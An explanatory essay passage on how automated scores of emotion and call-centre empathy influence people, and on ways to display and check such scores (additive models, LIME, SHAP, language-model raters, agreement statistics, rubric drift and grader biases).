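A score can also change what it is meant to measure. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) first surveyed 188 people, many of whom expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively. The researchers then gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measures the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. The system presented the readings as a sign of being "stressed" or "alert and engaged", or gave no interpretation.

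These labels significantly influenced the emotions people said they felt. As with the E-meter, participants described testing the system but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions. But people sweat when they are excited as well as when they are worried, so skin conductance alone can't justify either of the labels the designers supplied.

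The obvious way to check whether such a score is valid is to ask people how they feel and compare their answers with the score. If they have already seen the score, it may have influenced their answers and made the agreement look better than it should. Developers therefore need to collect the answers before showing people the score.

Costa and colleagues built EmotionCheck, a wristband that gives false feedback by vibrating like a heartbeat. In 2016 they reported that a slow vibration reduced people's anxiety. One explanation is that wearers took the beat for their own pulse and concluded that they were calm. An experiment with a similar device makes this less certain. In *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues told two groups of people waiting to give a speech that the device on their wrist was measuring their blood pressure. Only one group's device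 vibrated like a slow heartbeat, and that group was less anxious. These people had little reason to take the vibration for their pulse, so a slow rhythm may be soothing in itself.

*Wearables in ADHD*, a review of such devices, describes a longer trial that adds to the doubt. In the eight-week study, 49 young adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder received vibrations that were either linked to their heart rate or in fixed patterns. Both groups became less anxious, with no significant difference between them, and it is hard to say why without a group that had no vibrations. The skin-conductance experiment is therefore better evidence that people's feelings follow a system's interpretation, because the researchers varied that interpretation rather than a physical sensation.

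Scores can change behaviour too. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied this with an investment game. An investor has 10 units of money and can keep them or hand them all to a borrower. If the investor hands them over, the borrower receives 30 units and may return any amount *x*, so that

investor's payoff = *x*

borrower's payoff = 30 − *x*

The investor profits only if *x* is more than 10. All 566 participants played as borrowers, for real money at 10 US cents a unit. A machine-learning model used 12 traits from a questionnaire they had already answered to predict whether each of them would return more than 10. The researchers told some borrowers about the prediction and whether the investor had known it when deciding to invest. For other borrowers, the prediction came from a rule based on the judgements of human experts.

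Borrowers who heard of no prediction returned 12.15 units on average. The others moved towards whatever the prediction was:

| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | Average repayment if predicted to return more than 10 | Average repayment if predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |
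| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |

Bauer and Gill think there were two causes. The first is anchoring, in which people start from a number they are given and don't move far enough away from it. Borrowers took the prediction as a sign of what repayment was normal, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts. The second is that the prediction gave borrowers a convenient excuse. A borrower who learned that the investor had seen a bad prediction and invested anyway could decide that the investor never expected much. These borrowers guessed that the investor expected only 5.79 units, compared with 12.56 among those who heard of no prediction.

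Borrowers' guess was similarly low when the investor had overruled human experts, but they didn't act on it and returned 12.03. They assumed investors trusted experts more than algorithms, so they may have seen overruling an expert as an act of faith that they ought to reward.

Predictions changed repayments mainly when they were wrong. Borrowers whose answer to a survey question suggested that they usually return favours repaid 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 when the algorithm had predicted a low repayment and the investor knew it. Borrowers of the less generous type repaid 9.41 without a prediction and 12.46 after a favourable one. Correct predictions made no significant difference. The sorting into types is rough, because that single question correctly classified only 63.4 per cent of the people who heard of no prediction.

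The borrowers also stated what they would repay under each possible prediction before they knew which one was theirs, and the researchers then applied the answer that matched the real prediction. This method is standard, but people who consider a good and a bad prediction side by side may respond more strongly, because of the contrast, than someone who receives only one.

The researchers had told borrowers what kind of model the algorithm was and how it worked. On average, the borrowers guessed that it was right 62.8 per cent of the time, close to its 63 per cent accuracy in testing. They had a realistic idea of its quality, so gullibility doesn't explain why their repayments shifted towards its predictions.

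Disclosure also made the algorithm appear more accurate. Its accuracy was 19.4 per cent higher among borrowers who knew that the investor had seen the prediction than among those who had not heard of any prediction. Something similar could happen if an employer tells new staff that software predicts they will perform poorly. Some of them may put in less effort, and predictions that would have been wrong would then appear correct when compared with results.

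### Why some people reject a score

Bauer and Gill summarise decades of mixed results on how people respond to algorithms. Some studies find *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm that beats human judgement but makes mistakes, while others find *algorithm appreciation*, a tendency to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Which one appears depends partly on people's experience with the task, whether the algorithm disappoints their expectations, and whether they feel they are losing control of the decision. Most of this research concerns people who receive advice, who are in a different position from people who receive a score about themselves.

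The power-company agents who ignored the emotion tags could hear the customer's mood. The E-meter's users also had better evidence than the machine used, since they knew how they felt, yet many of them deferred to it. One likely reason is that the agents' evidence was more definite. An agent listening to a calm customer can clearly hear that the customer is calm when the tag appears. Someone who has just written about one bad event and two good ones may not have a settled view of their overall mood, so they can end up adopting the gauge's reading.

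Memory also limits what people can check. In *I Have a Narrow Thought Process*, Rader, Hautea and Munasinghe showed people the kinds of inferences that platforms such as Facebook and Google make about them. Participants tried to connect these inferences with how they saw themselves, but could draw only on what they remembered. A person may therefore reject a correct inference because they have forgotten the behaviour behind it.

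How much people know about a subject can affect why they trust an AI's feedback on it. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a generative AI system that gives people written feedback, rather than a score, on how they communicate with autistic people. One participant with little experience of autistic people trusted the feedback because they didn't consider themselves knowledgeable. Another, an engineering student with an autistic sibling, admitted to an "intrinsic" bias against AI but came to find the system useful because they could compare its feedback with what they knew. These are only two people, but the second had better grounds for accepting the feedback.

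People may also reject a score because it clashes with their own theory of how the system works. Springer and Whittaker (2018) ran experiments with a mood meter that really did analyse text. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, they report that even an explanation could undermine the confidence of users who already had such a theory.

The stakes probably matter too, because people with more to lose have a stronger reason to look for faults in a score. A British call-centre worker may lose pay over a low score, whereas nobody lost anything if the E-meter was wrong. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so this is a guess. Looking for faults can also go too far, since a worker who blames the software for every low score will sometimes dismiss fair criticism.

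People who reject a score may not escape its effects either. When the KnowMe researchers asked volunteers whether they would attach their profile to a mock job application, 10 of 17 said yes, although many disliked the idea of sharing it. Some feared that an employer would assume they had something to hide if they refused, and one said, "If they know you decline, that's more of a red flag".

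## Showing how a score is built

People who tested the E-meter had to guess how it worked because they could see only the gauge. An interface can instead show users the calculation, which takes just a few lines for a simple score.

The score in the following example is invented. A call centre rates its agents' empathy with the formula

empathy score = 50 + 4*a* − 3*i* − 0.5*s*

where *a* is the number of acknowledging phrases, such as "I can see why that's upsetting", *i* is the number of times the agent interrupts the customer, and *s* is the number of seconds of silence beyond the first ten. One call has two acknowledging phrases, five interruptions and 30 seconds of silence, so *s* is 20 and the score is

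50 + 8 − 15 − 10 = 33

An agent who sees only "Empathy: 33" can't tell what lowered the score. If the formula showed that silence lowered it, the agent might reply that they were waiting for a customer's record to load.

### Contributions and baselines

Whether 33 is low depends on what the agent compares it with. Suppose the average call at this centre has three acknowledging phrases, two interruptions and 20 seconds of silence, which gives a score of 51. Each input's contribution is its weight in the formula multiplied by the difference between this call and the average.

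| Input | This call | Average call | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging phrases | 2 | 3 | +4 | −4 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 2 | −3 | −9 |
| Seconds of silence beyond ten | 20 | 10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Total | | | | −18 |

Subtracting 18 from the average of 51 gives 33, and the agent can see that interruptions account for half of the gap. But the average call is only one possible baseline. The next table shows how the same call's score breaks down against three other baselines, which are also invented.

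| Baseline | Baseline's score | Acknowledging phrases | Interruptions | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average call | 51 | −4 | −9 | −5 | −18 |
| Call with none of the three | 50 | +8 | −15 | −10 | −17 |
| Model call from a training course (*a* = 6, *i* = 0, *s* = 0) | 74 | −16 | −15 | −10 | −41 |
| Agent's typical call last month (*a* = 1, *i* = 6, *s* = 24) | 24 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +9 |

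Every row is correct and gives a score of 33, but the agent's two acknowledging phrases count against them in the first row and for them in the second. A coach who used the training call would start with acknowledgement, while one who used the average call would start with interruptions. The last row shows an agent improving on every measure.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reduce the issue to the question "Compared to what?" They argue that every method of dividing up a prediction makes assumptions about that comparison, and that anyone who reports contributions should report the baseline too. Researchers who explain models of physical systems agree. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends publishing the baseline because different baselines answer different questions, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) demonstrates this by explaining one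 model with two different baselines.

Some baselines are also easier to understand than others. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases using bar charts of contributions. They rated charts with a baseline of zero as more confusing than average, even though that baseline scored best on one of the standard automatic tests of explanations. A likely reason is that a case in which every input is zero doesn't resemble anything a reviewer has seen.

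Some commercial products build the baseline into the score. NICE's *Agent Behavior Insights Report*, the documentation for a call-scoring tool, describes points that depend on how a call ranks against all others. For each behaviour, a call in the top 10 per cent gets 10 points and the next 25 per cent get 6. The middle 30 per cent don't count, the 25 per cent below them get 4, and the bottom 10 per cent get 0. An agent's percentage is the points received divided by the points available. Six calls marked 10, 6, 0, 0, not counted and 6 earn 22 points out of 50, or 44 per cent.

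Under these rules, an agent whose calls were distributed the same way as everyone else's would get 50 per cent. If every agent became much kinder, a tenth of all calls would still get zero. The tool marks low scores with a frown, which NICE says means the agent "didn't meet the performance level expected by the AI model". A plainer explanation would be that most other calls ranked higher.

### What to put on the screen

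The first thing to add to a bare score is the name of the proxy, next to the name of the construct. Genesys' *Understand agent empathy analysis*, a help page for another supplier's call-centre software, shows why this matters. Genesys describes its empathy score as reflecting the agent's "ability to understand and relate to the customer's emotions and concerns". The software classifies the agent's phrases as empathetic, neutral or unhelpful, and calculates

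empathy score = 100 × (*E* − *U*) / (*E* + *U*)

where *E* is the number of empathetic phrases and *U* the number of unhelpful ones. A call with two empathetic and three unhelpful phrases scores −20.

The unhelpful class includes impatience and bad language, but also not knowing how to handle the customer's problem. One of its examples is "There is nothing we can do". A kind but badly trained agent would therefore lose points for empathy, and so might one who truthfully tells a customer that the firm doesn't give refunds. Users can spot this much more easily if the score is labelled "empathetic phrases against unhelpful phrases" rather than "empathy". A proxy's name can also overstate what the software measures. "Acknowledging phrases" in the invented score sounds like a person's judgement, when the software may only be matching a list of stock expressions.

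Units and a range let the agent judge how much a difference matters. In the invented score, a three-point difference is equivalent to one interruption. The range is harder to give because the formula has no upper or lower limit. A call with 15 acknowledging phrases and no interruptions or long silences would score 110. A designer who wants a dial from 0 to 100 will probably cut off scores outside that range, and then the contributions for those calls won't add up to the score shown.

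Users may also overestimate how hard it is to reach the top of a stated range. Genesys' score runs from −100 to +100, and one empathetic phrase is enough for the full 100 if the agent says nothing unhelpful. A call with 20 empathetic phrases and two unhelpful ones gets 82.

With a list of contributions, an agent can see how each input affected the score and check the addition. What-if controls build on this list by recalculating the score when a user changes an input. But agents and coaches are likely to treat the list as advice on handling calls, when it reliably shows only how the formula works. Three stock apologies would add 12 points to any call, even one where they irritated the customer.

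The contributions depend on the counts, so the interface should link each count to the moments in the recording that produced it. Genesys' *Work with agent empathy analysis* describes markers that show empathetic and unhelpful phrases on the call's sound wave, in the transcript and in a list of events. Clicking a marker on the sound wave or in the list takes the user to the phrase in the transcript. Highlighting words in a written text serves the same purpose, as in Springer and Whittaker's working mood meter.

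Suppose the agent in the invented example clicks through the five interruptions and finds that two of them are "mm-hm", said while the customer was talking. Without those two, the score would be 39. If the centre agreed that "mm-hm" was an acknowledgement, the score would be 47, close to the average. The agent can make this case using only the recording, with no knowledge of the software. Links to the recording are probably the most useful addition to a bare score for someone who thinks the software has misheard them.

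Tracing works much better for things the software counted by mistake than for things it missed. If the speech recogniser fails on a strong accent, an acknowledging phrase may leave no marker, and the agent has to listen to the whole call to find it. Evidence can also expire before someone needs it. NICE's report lets managers play calls back but holds at most 90 days of data, so it is little help to an agent who first hears about a low score at an annual review. Even when a marker correctly points to an interruption, it doesn't show that the interruption was unkind.

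The display should also show how far out the score may be. Suppose the centre checks its software against human listeners and finds that the counts are typically wrong by one acknowledging phrase, two interruptions and four seconds of silence. If these errors are independent, the typical error in the score is

√((4 × 1)² + (3 × 2)² + (0.5 × 4)²) = √56 ≈ 7.5 points

An agent on 33 and a colleague on 38 may then be no different, whereas the gap between 33 and the average of 51 is more than twice the typical error. Some systems also show a model's confidence in a label, for example that a sound is 70 per cent likely to be an interruption. This figure is useful only if about 70 per cent of the labels given that confidence are correct. Genesys gives no error rate for its classification of phrases.

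The error margin can give a false sense of security because it covers only mistakes in counting interruptions. It would be the same size even if interruptions had nothing to do with empathy.

Finally, the display can list what the score leaves out. The invented score doesn't account for the agent's tone of voice, whether the customer's problem was solved, or the reason for a silence. A manager who reads that list may hesitate to compare an agent who handles bereavements with one who handles password resets. Listing specific omissions is more useful than a notice that AI can make mistakes, which gives users nothing to check. But no list can be complete, and a firm could cite the list to deflect criticism while still treating the score as a full measure of empathy.

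### Models built to be readable

The invented score is easy to display because an interruption lowers it by three points in every call. In Genesys' formula, the effect of a phrase depends on the rest of the call. One unhelpful phrase lowers the score from 100 to 0 in a call with a single empathetic phrase, but in a call with 20 empathetic and two unhelpful phrases, one more unhelpful phrase lowers it only from 82 to 74.

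A designer can still print that formula in full. That is impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters, and a score produced by prompting a language model may not have a fixed list of inputs. Designers who want to show how much each input contributes can either choose a model that keeps the inputs separate or keep the complex model and approximate it afterwards.

A *generalised additive model* keeps them separate. It has the form

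*g*(*y*) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where *y* is the prediction, β₀ is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve that the software learns from data for one input. The function *g* puts the prediction on a scale where the parts can be added. The invented score is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With curves, a short silence could cost nothing and a long one progressively more.

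The interface finds an input's contribution by reading the height of its curve at the input's value. This contribution is exact, because the model makes its prediction by adding up those same heights. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) stresses this advantage of the *explainable boosting machine*, a version of this model from Microsoft Research that builds each curve out of many small decision trees.

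*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes the best-known case in which such a curve exposed a fault. Caruana and colleagues had trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. According to one of its 56 components, a history of asthma lowered the risk, which no doctor would believe. Patients with asthma had probably survived more often because they received prompt, aggressive treatment. The model was very accurate on test data, but it could have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic patient who had not yet had that treatment. Because asthma had its own component, an expert could find the problem and set that component to zero.

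Readable models are often at least as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are a moderate number of meaningful quantities, though they used to have a reputation for being less accurate. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that on one collection of datasets the explainable boosting machine ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees in a way people can't easily follow. But raw sound and text can involve millions of inputs that mean little individually, and Weld notes that additive models do much worse on them.

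A call-scoring system could use both kinds of model. A neural network could turn the sound into counts of interruptions and acknowledging phrases, and an additive model could turn the counts into a score. The agent would then see exactly how the counts produced the score, but nobody could read how the neural network produced the counts. This is a good reason to link the counts to the recording even when the formula is shown.

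An additive model can also be hard to read in practice. Many current versions include terms that depend on two inputs, for instance because a silence matters more after an interruption. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these models' curves and contour maps are often so irregular that an expert couldn't check them against what is known about the subject. Koike restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley. On six datasets, a model with 15 such terms was about as accurate as standard additive models without two-input terms, and on some it came close to those with them.

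Koike's illustration estimates whether passengers on the Titanic survived. For one passenger, the starting value is −0.010, and the three terms add 0.005 for class and sex, −2.012 for age and class, and 0.097 for sex and having no spouse or siblings aboard. The total is about −1.92, nearly all of it from the term for age and class. These figures are log-odds, and −1.92 corresponds to a 13 per cent chance of survival. The effect of a contribution on that chance depends on the starting point, so −2.012 lowers a 50 per cent chance to 12 per cent but a 5 per cent chance to 0.7 per cent. If a bar chart of log-odds isn't clearly labelled, readers may mistake the values for percentage points.

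Even when a model shows a feature's exact contribution to a score, that contribution comes from a curve that might have looked different with other training data. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) addresses how to produce well-calibrated estimates of this uncertainty, which an interface could show as a band around each curve.

### LIME

When the model is too complex to read, an interface can show the contributions from a simpler model that imitates it near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain the score of a call transcript, LIME would go through these steps:

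1. Represent the transcript as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Ask the complex model to score every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original, according to exp(−*D*²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few words to these scores and display the weights.

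The method does not need access to a model's internals, so a firm could apply it to software whose workings the supplier keeps secret. It can also reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. For one message, the words that affected the result included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

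The weights describe the simpler model, and the method assumes that this model behaves like the real one near the case in question. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the real model is highly non-linear there. They suggested estimating how closely the two models agree and showing users the estimate.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested that agreement for the general approach. Burger trained a neural network on an artificial problem, chose 50 points where it was almost exactly undecided, and fitted a simple model around each. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but about twice that, 0.109, close to the point itself. Only 4.3 per cent of the test cases lay that close, so the overall average understated the error near the points being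 explained. At those exact points, the simple models were wrong by 19 percentage points on average. Points where a model is undecided are a hard test, but people most want explanations for scores of this kind, such as those just below a pass mark.

The altered copies can also mislead, because some describe impossible cases. A model's response to a call with minus two interruptions, for example, is a poor guide to how it treats real calls. When Burger added random noise to five numerical columns of census data, about 73 per cent of the records became impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Many people have neither, and noise makes each of the two zeros negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of their copies. LIME's standard sampler, which Burger tried on a different set of columns, produced such impossible values only 0.2 per cent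 of the time.

Burger also ran LIME on 250 census records and compared its standard copies with copies based on similar real people. The most important input differed in 90 per cent of cases, and the standard version imitated the model less closely. The two set-ups differed in several ways, and Burger warns against generalising the result to all uses of LIME. But it shows that an agent's "main reason" for a low score can depend on a setting they have never heard of. Newer variants may do better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) presents one that was more faithful than standard LIME and varied less.

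### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The rule handles cases where an input's effect depends on which other inputs have already changed.

Suppose a typical call has four empathetic phrases and one unhelpful one, which Genesys' formula would score at 60. The call to be explained has two empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones, and scores −20, so the explanation has to divide an 80-point drop between the two counts. If the empathetic count changes first, the score falls from 60 to 33.3, and the change in the unhelpful count then lowers it to −20. If the unhelpful count changes first, the score falls from 60 to 14.3, and the change in the empathetic count then lowers it to −20. SHAP averages each count's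 contribution across the two orders.

| Order of change | Empathetic phrases | Unhelpful phrases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic first | −26.7 | −53.3 | −80 |
| Unhelpful first | −34.3 | −45.7 | −80 |
| Average (SHAP) | −30.5 | −49.5 | −80 |

With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

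where *n* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The contributions always add up to the gap between the score and the baseline. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, each one is the weight multiplied by the difference from the average, so SHAP would reproduce the −4, −9 and −5 of the invented score.

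Calculating this exactly soon becomes impractical, since 20 inputs have more than a million possible sets. Software usually works from a sample instead, so the result can change between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same models and cases with different samples of 100 background records. In the worst setting they highlight, a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important input 42.9 per cent of the time. On two smaller datasets, the usual top input kept its place in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary.

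Another difficulty is how to represent an unknown input. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other records, drawn either from all the data or only from records that resemble the case. Using similar records avoids odd combinations, but it can give credit to an input that the model does not use. For example, if long silences tend to accompany interruptions, silence may get some of the credit for a score even when the model counts only interruptions.

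The ranking also depends on how developers define the inputs. If the invented call centre split interruptions into three types, and this call had one more of each than average, the single −9 would become three entries of −3. Silence, at −5, would then top the list, although the score would be the same. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that ordinary choices, such as how to encode age or race, can change an input's apparent importance, and that someone could exploit these choices to hide discrimination.

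Explanation methods often disagree because they involve so many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

It is also unclear how much these charts help their users. Across 3,735 case reviews, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP with no explanation at all. No version reliably made reviewers more accurate, but three made them significantly more confident. The reviewers were judging other people's cases and had no recording to check the charts against, so the result may not apply to an agent who can click on an interruption and hear what happened.

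## Scores given by a language model

The methods in the previous section divide a score among inputs that someone has already defined, such as words or interruptions. Many newer analytics have no such list. They pass a transcript to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and ask it for a rating. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 sources on AI in therapist training and found both general GPT models and purpose-built software in use.

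Language models are attractive partly because a firm can write its criteria in ordinary English. The talk-move tools for teachers learned their rule from labelled examples, so nobody could read it. A language model's instructions fit on a page and an agent can dispute them, but it is much harder to see what the model does with them.

### From a rubric to a rating

The model receives one long text made up of instructions, a rubric and the transcript. A rubric describes what earns each mark. An invented one for empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5, might include these entries:

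- 5: The agent names the customer's feeling and changes how they handle the call because of it.
- 3: The agent acknowledges the feeling in general terms.
- 1: The agent ignores or dismisses the feeling.

Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model combines these numbers, using billions of weights that its developers set by training, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The rating for empathy is the token the software picks where the instructions ask for a number, not a total of points added up for empathy.

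Suppose that at this point the model gives "2" a probability of 15 per cent, "3" 50 per cent, "4" 30 per cent and "5" 5 per cent. The average rating is

2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.25

If the software picks tokens at random in these proportions, the call gets a 3 only half the time. If it always picks the most likely token, the call gets a 3 every time, even though the probabilities are the same. The score then looks perfectly reliable only because the interface no longer shows the uncertainty.

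Many systems have the model write out its reasons before it gives a rating. The rating may then be almost certain given those reasons, even though another run would produce different reasons and a different rating. To see how much the ratings vary, a firm has to repeat both steps.

### What an interface can still show

The designer can display the exact rubric, although they can't list each input's contribution to the score as they could for an additive model. They should also display the rest of the instructions, because a line such as "be strict" can matter more than the wording of any one mark. They should include the model version, since an update by the supplier may change scores even when no agent has changed anything.

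The interface can also show the passages the model quotes to support its rating. Language models sometimes invent quotations, but ordinary software can search the transcript for each one and reject any it doesn't find. An agent who reads a genuine quotation can reply that the customer was joking, or that the speech recogniser got the words wrong. The quotation doesn't prove that the passage led to the rating, and a model asked to justify a low rating can probably find a passage that seems to support it in any half-hour call.

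Repeated ratings show how much a score depends on chance. In the following invented example, a firm has the model rate one call 15 times, five times with each of three versions of the instructions.

| Instruction | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Rate the agent's empathy" | 3, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.6 |
| "Rate how well the agent understood the customer's feelings" | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| "Rate the agent's empathy. Be strict" | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.4 |

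Ratings given under the same instruction have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging reduces this error. The typical error in an average of five runs is 0.5/√5, or about 0.2, and with 100 runs it is 0.05. But the averages for the three instructions differ by as much as 1.8 points, and more runs will not reduce that difference. If the pass mark is 3, the agent passes under two instructions and fails under the third. If a firm reported "3.60 ± 0.05" after 100 runs of the first instruction, the ±0.05 would not include the differences between instructions.

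Real models can be this sensitive to the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, measured against expert judgements. Under the standard prompt, the open model Llama-3.3-70B identified every sound proposal but only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones, so it approved nearly everything. Under the benchmark's "aggressive" prompt, it identified 55.6 per cent of the unsound proposals and 74.4 per cent of the sound ones. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and stronger models may shift less, but a firm can test its own tool in an afternoon.

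If the reworded instructions mean the same thing, the spread in scores is a fault in the measurement. But an instruction to "be strict" sets a different standard, and someone at the firm has to decide which standard agents should meet. It would help agents to see that the firm made this choice.

### Agreement with trained raters

A model can give the same rating under every wording and still be wrong, so a firm also needs to compare it with people who know how to rate calls. Raw agreement is a poor measure. Suppose the model and a trained listener each pass 80 calls out of 100 and reach the same verdict on 76. Two raters who passed 80 per cent of calls at random would agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

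κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Results are much better on some tasks. Hammerfald and colleagues, one of the teams in the therapy review, used software to identify specific counselling skills and reported a kappa of 0.69 against human ratings. The invented call centre would need agreement on about 90 calls out of 100 to match that kappa. Most of the tools that da Silva and colleagues place in this category are classifiers rather than general models following a rubric, so a general model given only a prompt may not do as well.

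Empathy is harder to score automatically. Lubbe and colleagues, in the same review, reported a correlation of 0.60 between automated and human empathy ratings. A straight-line relationship with the human ratings therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation in the automated ones (0.60 squared). Correlation is also unaffected by a constant error, so a model that scored everyone one point too low could still correlate perfectly with its human raters.

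Other tasks require the rater to judge whether something will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, as judged by experienced researchers. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would get 50. The margin of error was about ten points either way, so even this result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The estimate for humans was 77 per cent, based on drawing each proposal's score from a different researcher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

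The human figure also depends on which pairs the benchmark includes. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53 per cent. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This is sensible for a test, but an employer has to score every call, including those on which good supervisors would disagree, and for these there may be no human standard for a model to match.

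The results for the three tasks differ roughly as one would expect. A counselling skill such as restating what the client said can be seen in the transcript. Empathy depends partly on the words and partly on how the client took them, and the quality of a research plan depends on events that haven't happened. A supplier's agreement figure for one quality is therefore a poor guide to agreement on another, so the interface should give a figure for each.

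It should also count bad calls that were passed separately from good calls that were failed. Suppose 20 calls in 100 are bad. One tool misses ten of them and fails no good calls, while another catches all 20 but also fails ten good ones. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but only the second gives agents fails they don't deserve.

### Criteria that change during grading

The human ratings are less fixed than a reader might assume from an agreement figure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check the output of language models. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several automatic checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. A report card then shows how closely the checks and marks match.

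Shankar and colleagues had nine people who used language models in their companies' products grade model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their minds about the criteria, and some went back to alter earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people saw, which implies that nobody could have written the complete list beforehand. The sample was small, and the participants were judging text from a machine rather than colleagues, but the problem is familiar from marking essays.

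When a call centre changes the rubric a language model uses to score calls, the old and new scores measure different things. Suppose a manager writes an empathy rubric in March. In May they listen to a call in which the agent stays silent while a bereaved client cries, and they add that silence can be empathetic. This is probably an improvement, but an agent's average may then rise only because of the new sentence. The interface needs to attach the rubric version to each score, and the firm should either rescore the old calls or stop comparing them with new ones.

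Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each set of proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in two pairs, and then revise their scores. Discussion and revision, together with keeping only strongly confident preferences, raised estimated agreement from 53 to 68 per cent. They compared one pair with the other, so people giving way to their own partner can't explain the rise. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A firm that collects human ratings once, from people who never talk to each other, may build such misreadings into its standard.

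### Biases that an average can hide

A language model's scores may agree well with people's overall and still be unfair to some texts. Language models asked to choose the best of several answers can consistently favour one position in the list, according to research that Shankar and colleagues cite. Seemingly trivial formatting changes can also affect the result. Developers can easily test the effect of order by swapping the answers and running the comparison again.

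The length of a call may also affect its scores, because a long call contains more passages that fit a rubric's description of empathy or impatience. A firm can check this by testing whether the model's scores rise or fall with length among calls that human raters scored equally.

A model may also give higher scores to text that it wrote or that resembles its own writing. Where an AI assistant drafts replies, an agent who reads out the draft could therefore score higher with the same model than one who uses their own words. A model's grading of its own work is suspect in any case. Shankar and colleagues recall a paper by MIT researchers which reported that GPT-4 could excel in the university's electrical engineering and computer science exams. Other researchers debunked the paper within hours, partly because it had relied on GPT-4 to grade itself.

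Young and colleagues found that trainee therapists who received AI feedback improved more than earlier groups, but AI also scored the improvement. da Silva and colleagues point out that this limits what anyone can conclude about competence. The trainees may have become better therapists or just learned to do what the software scores highly.

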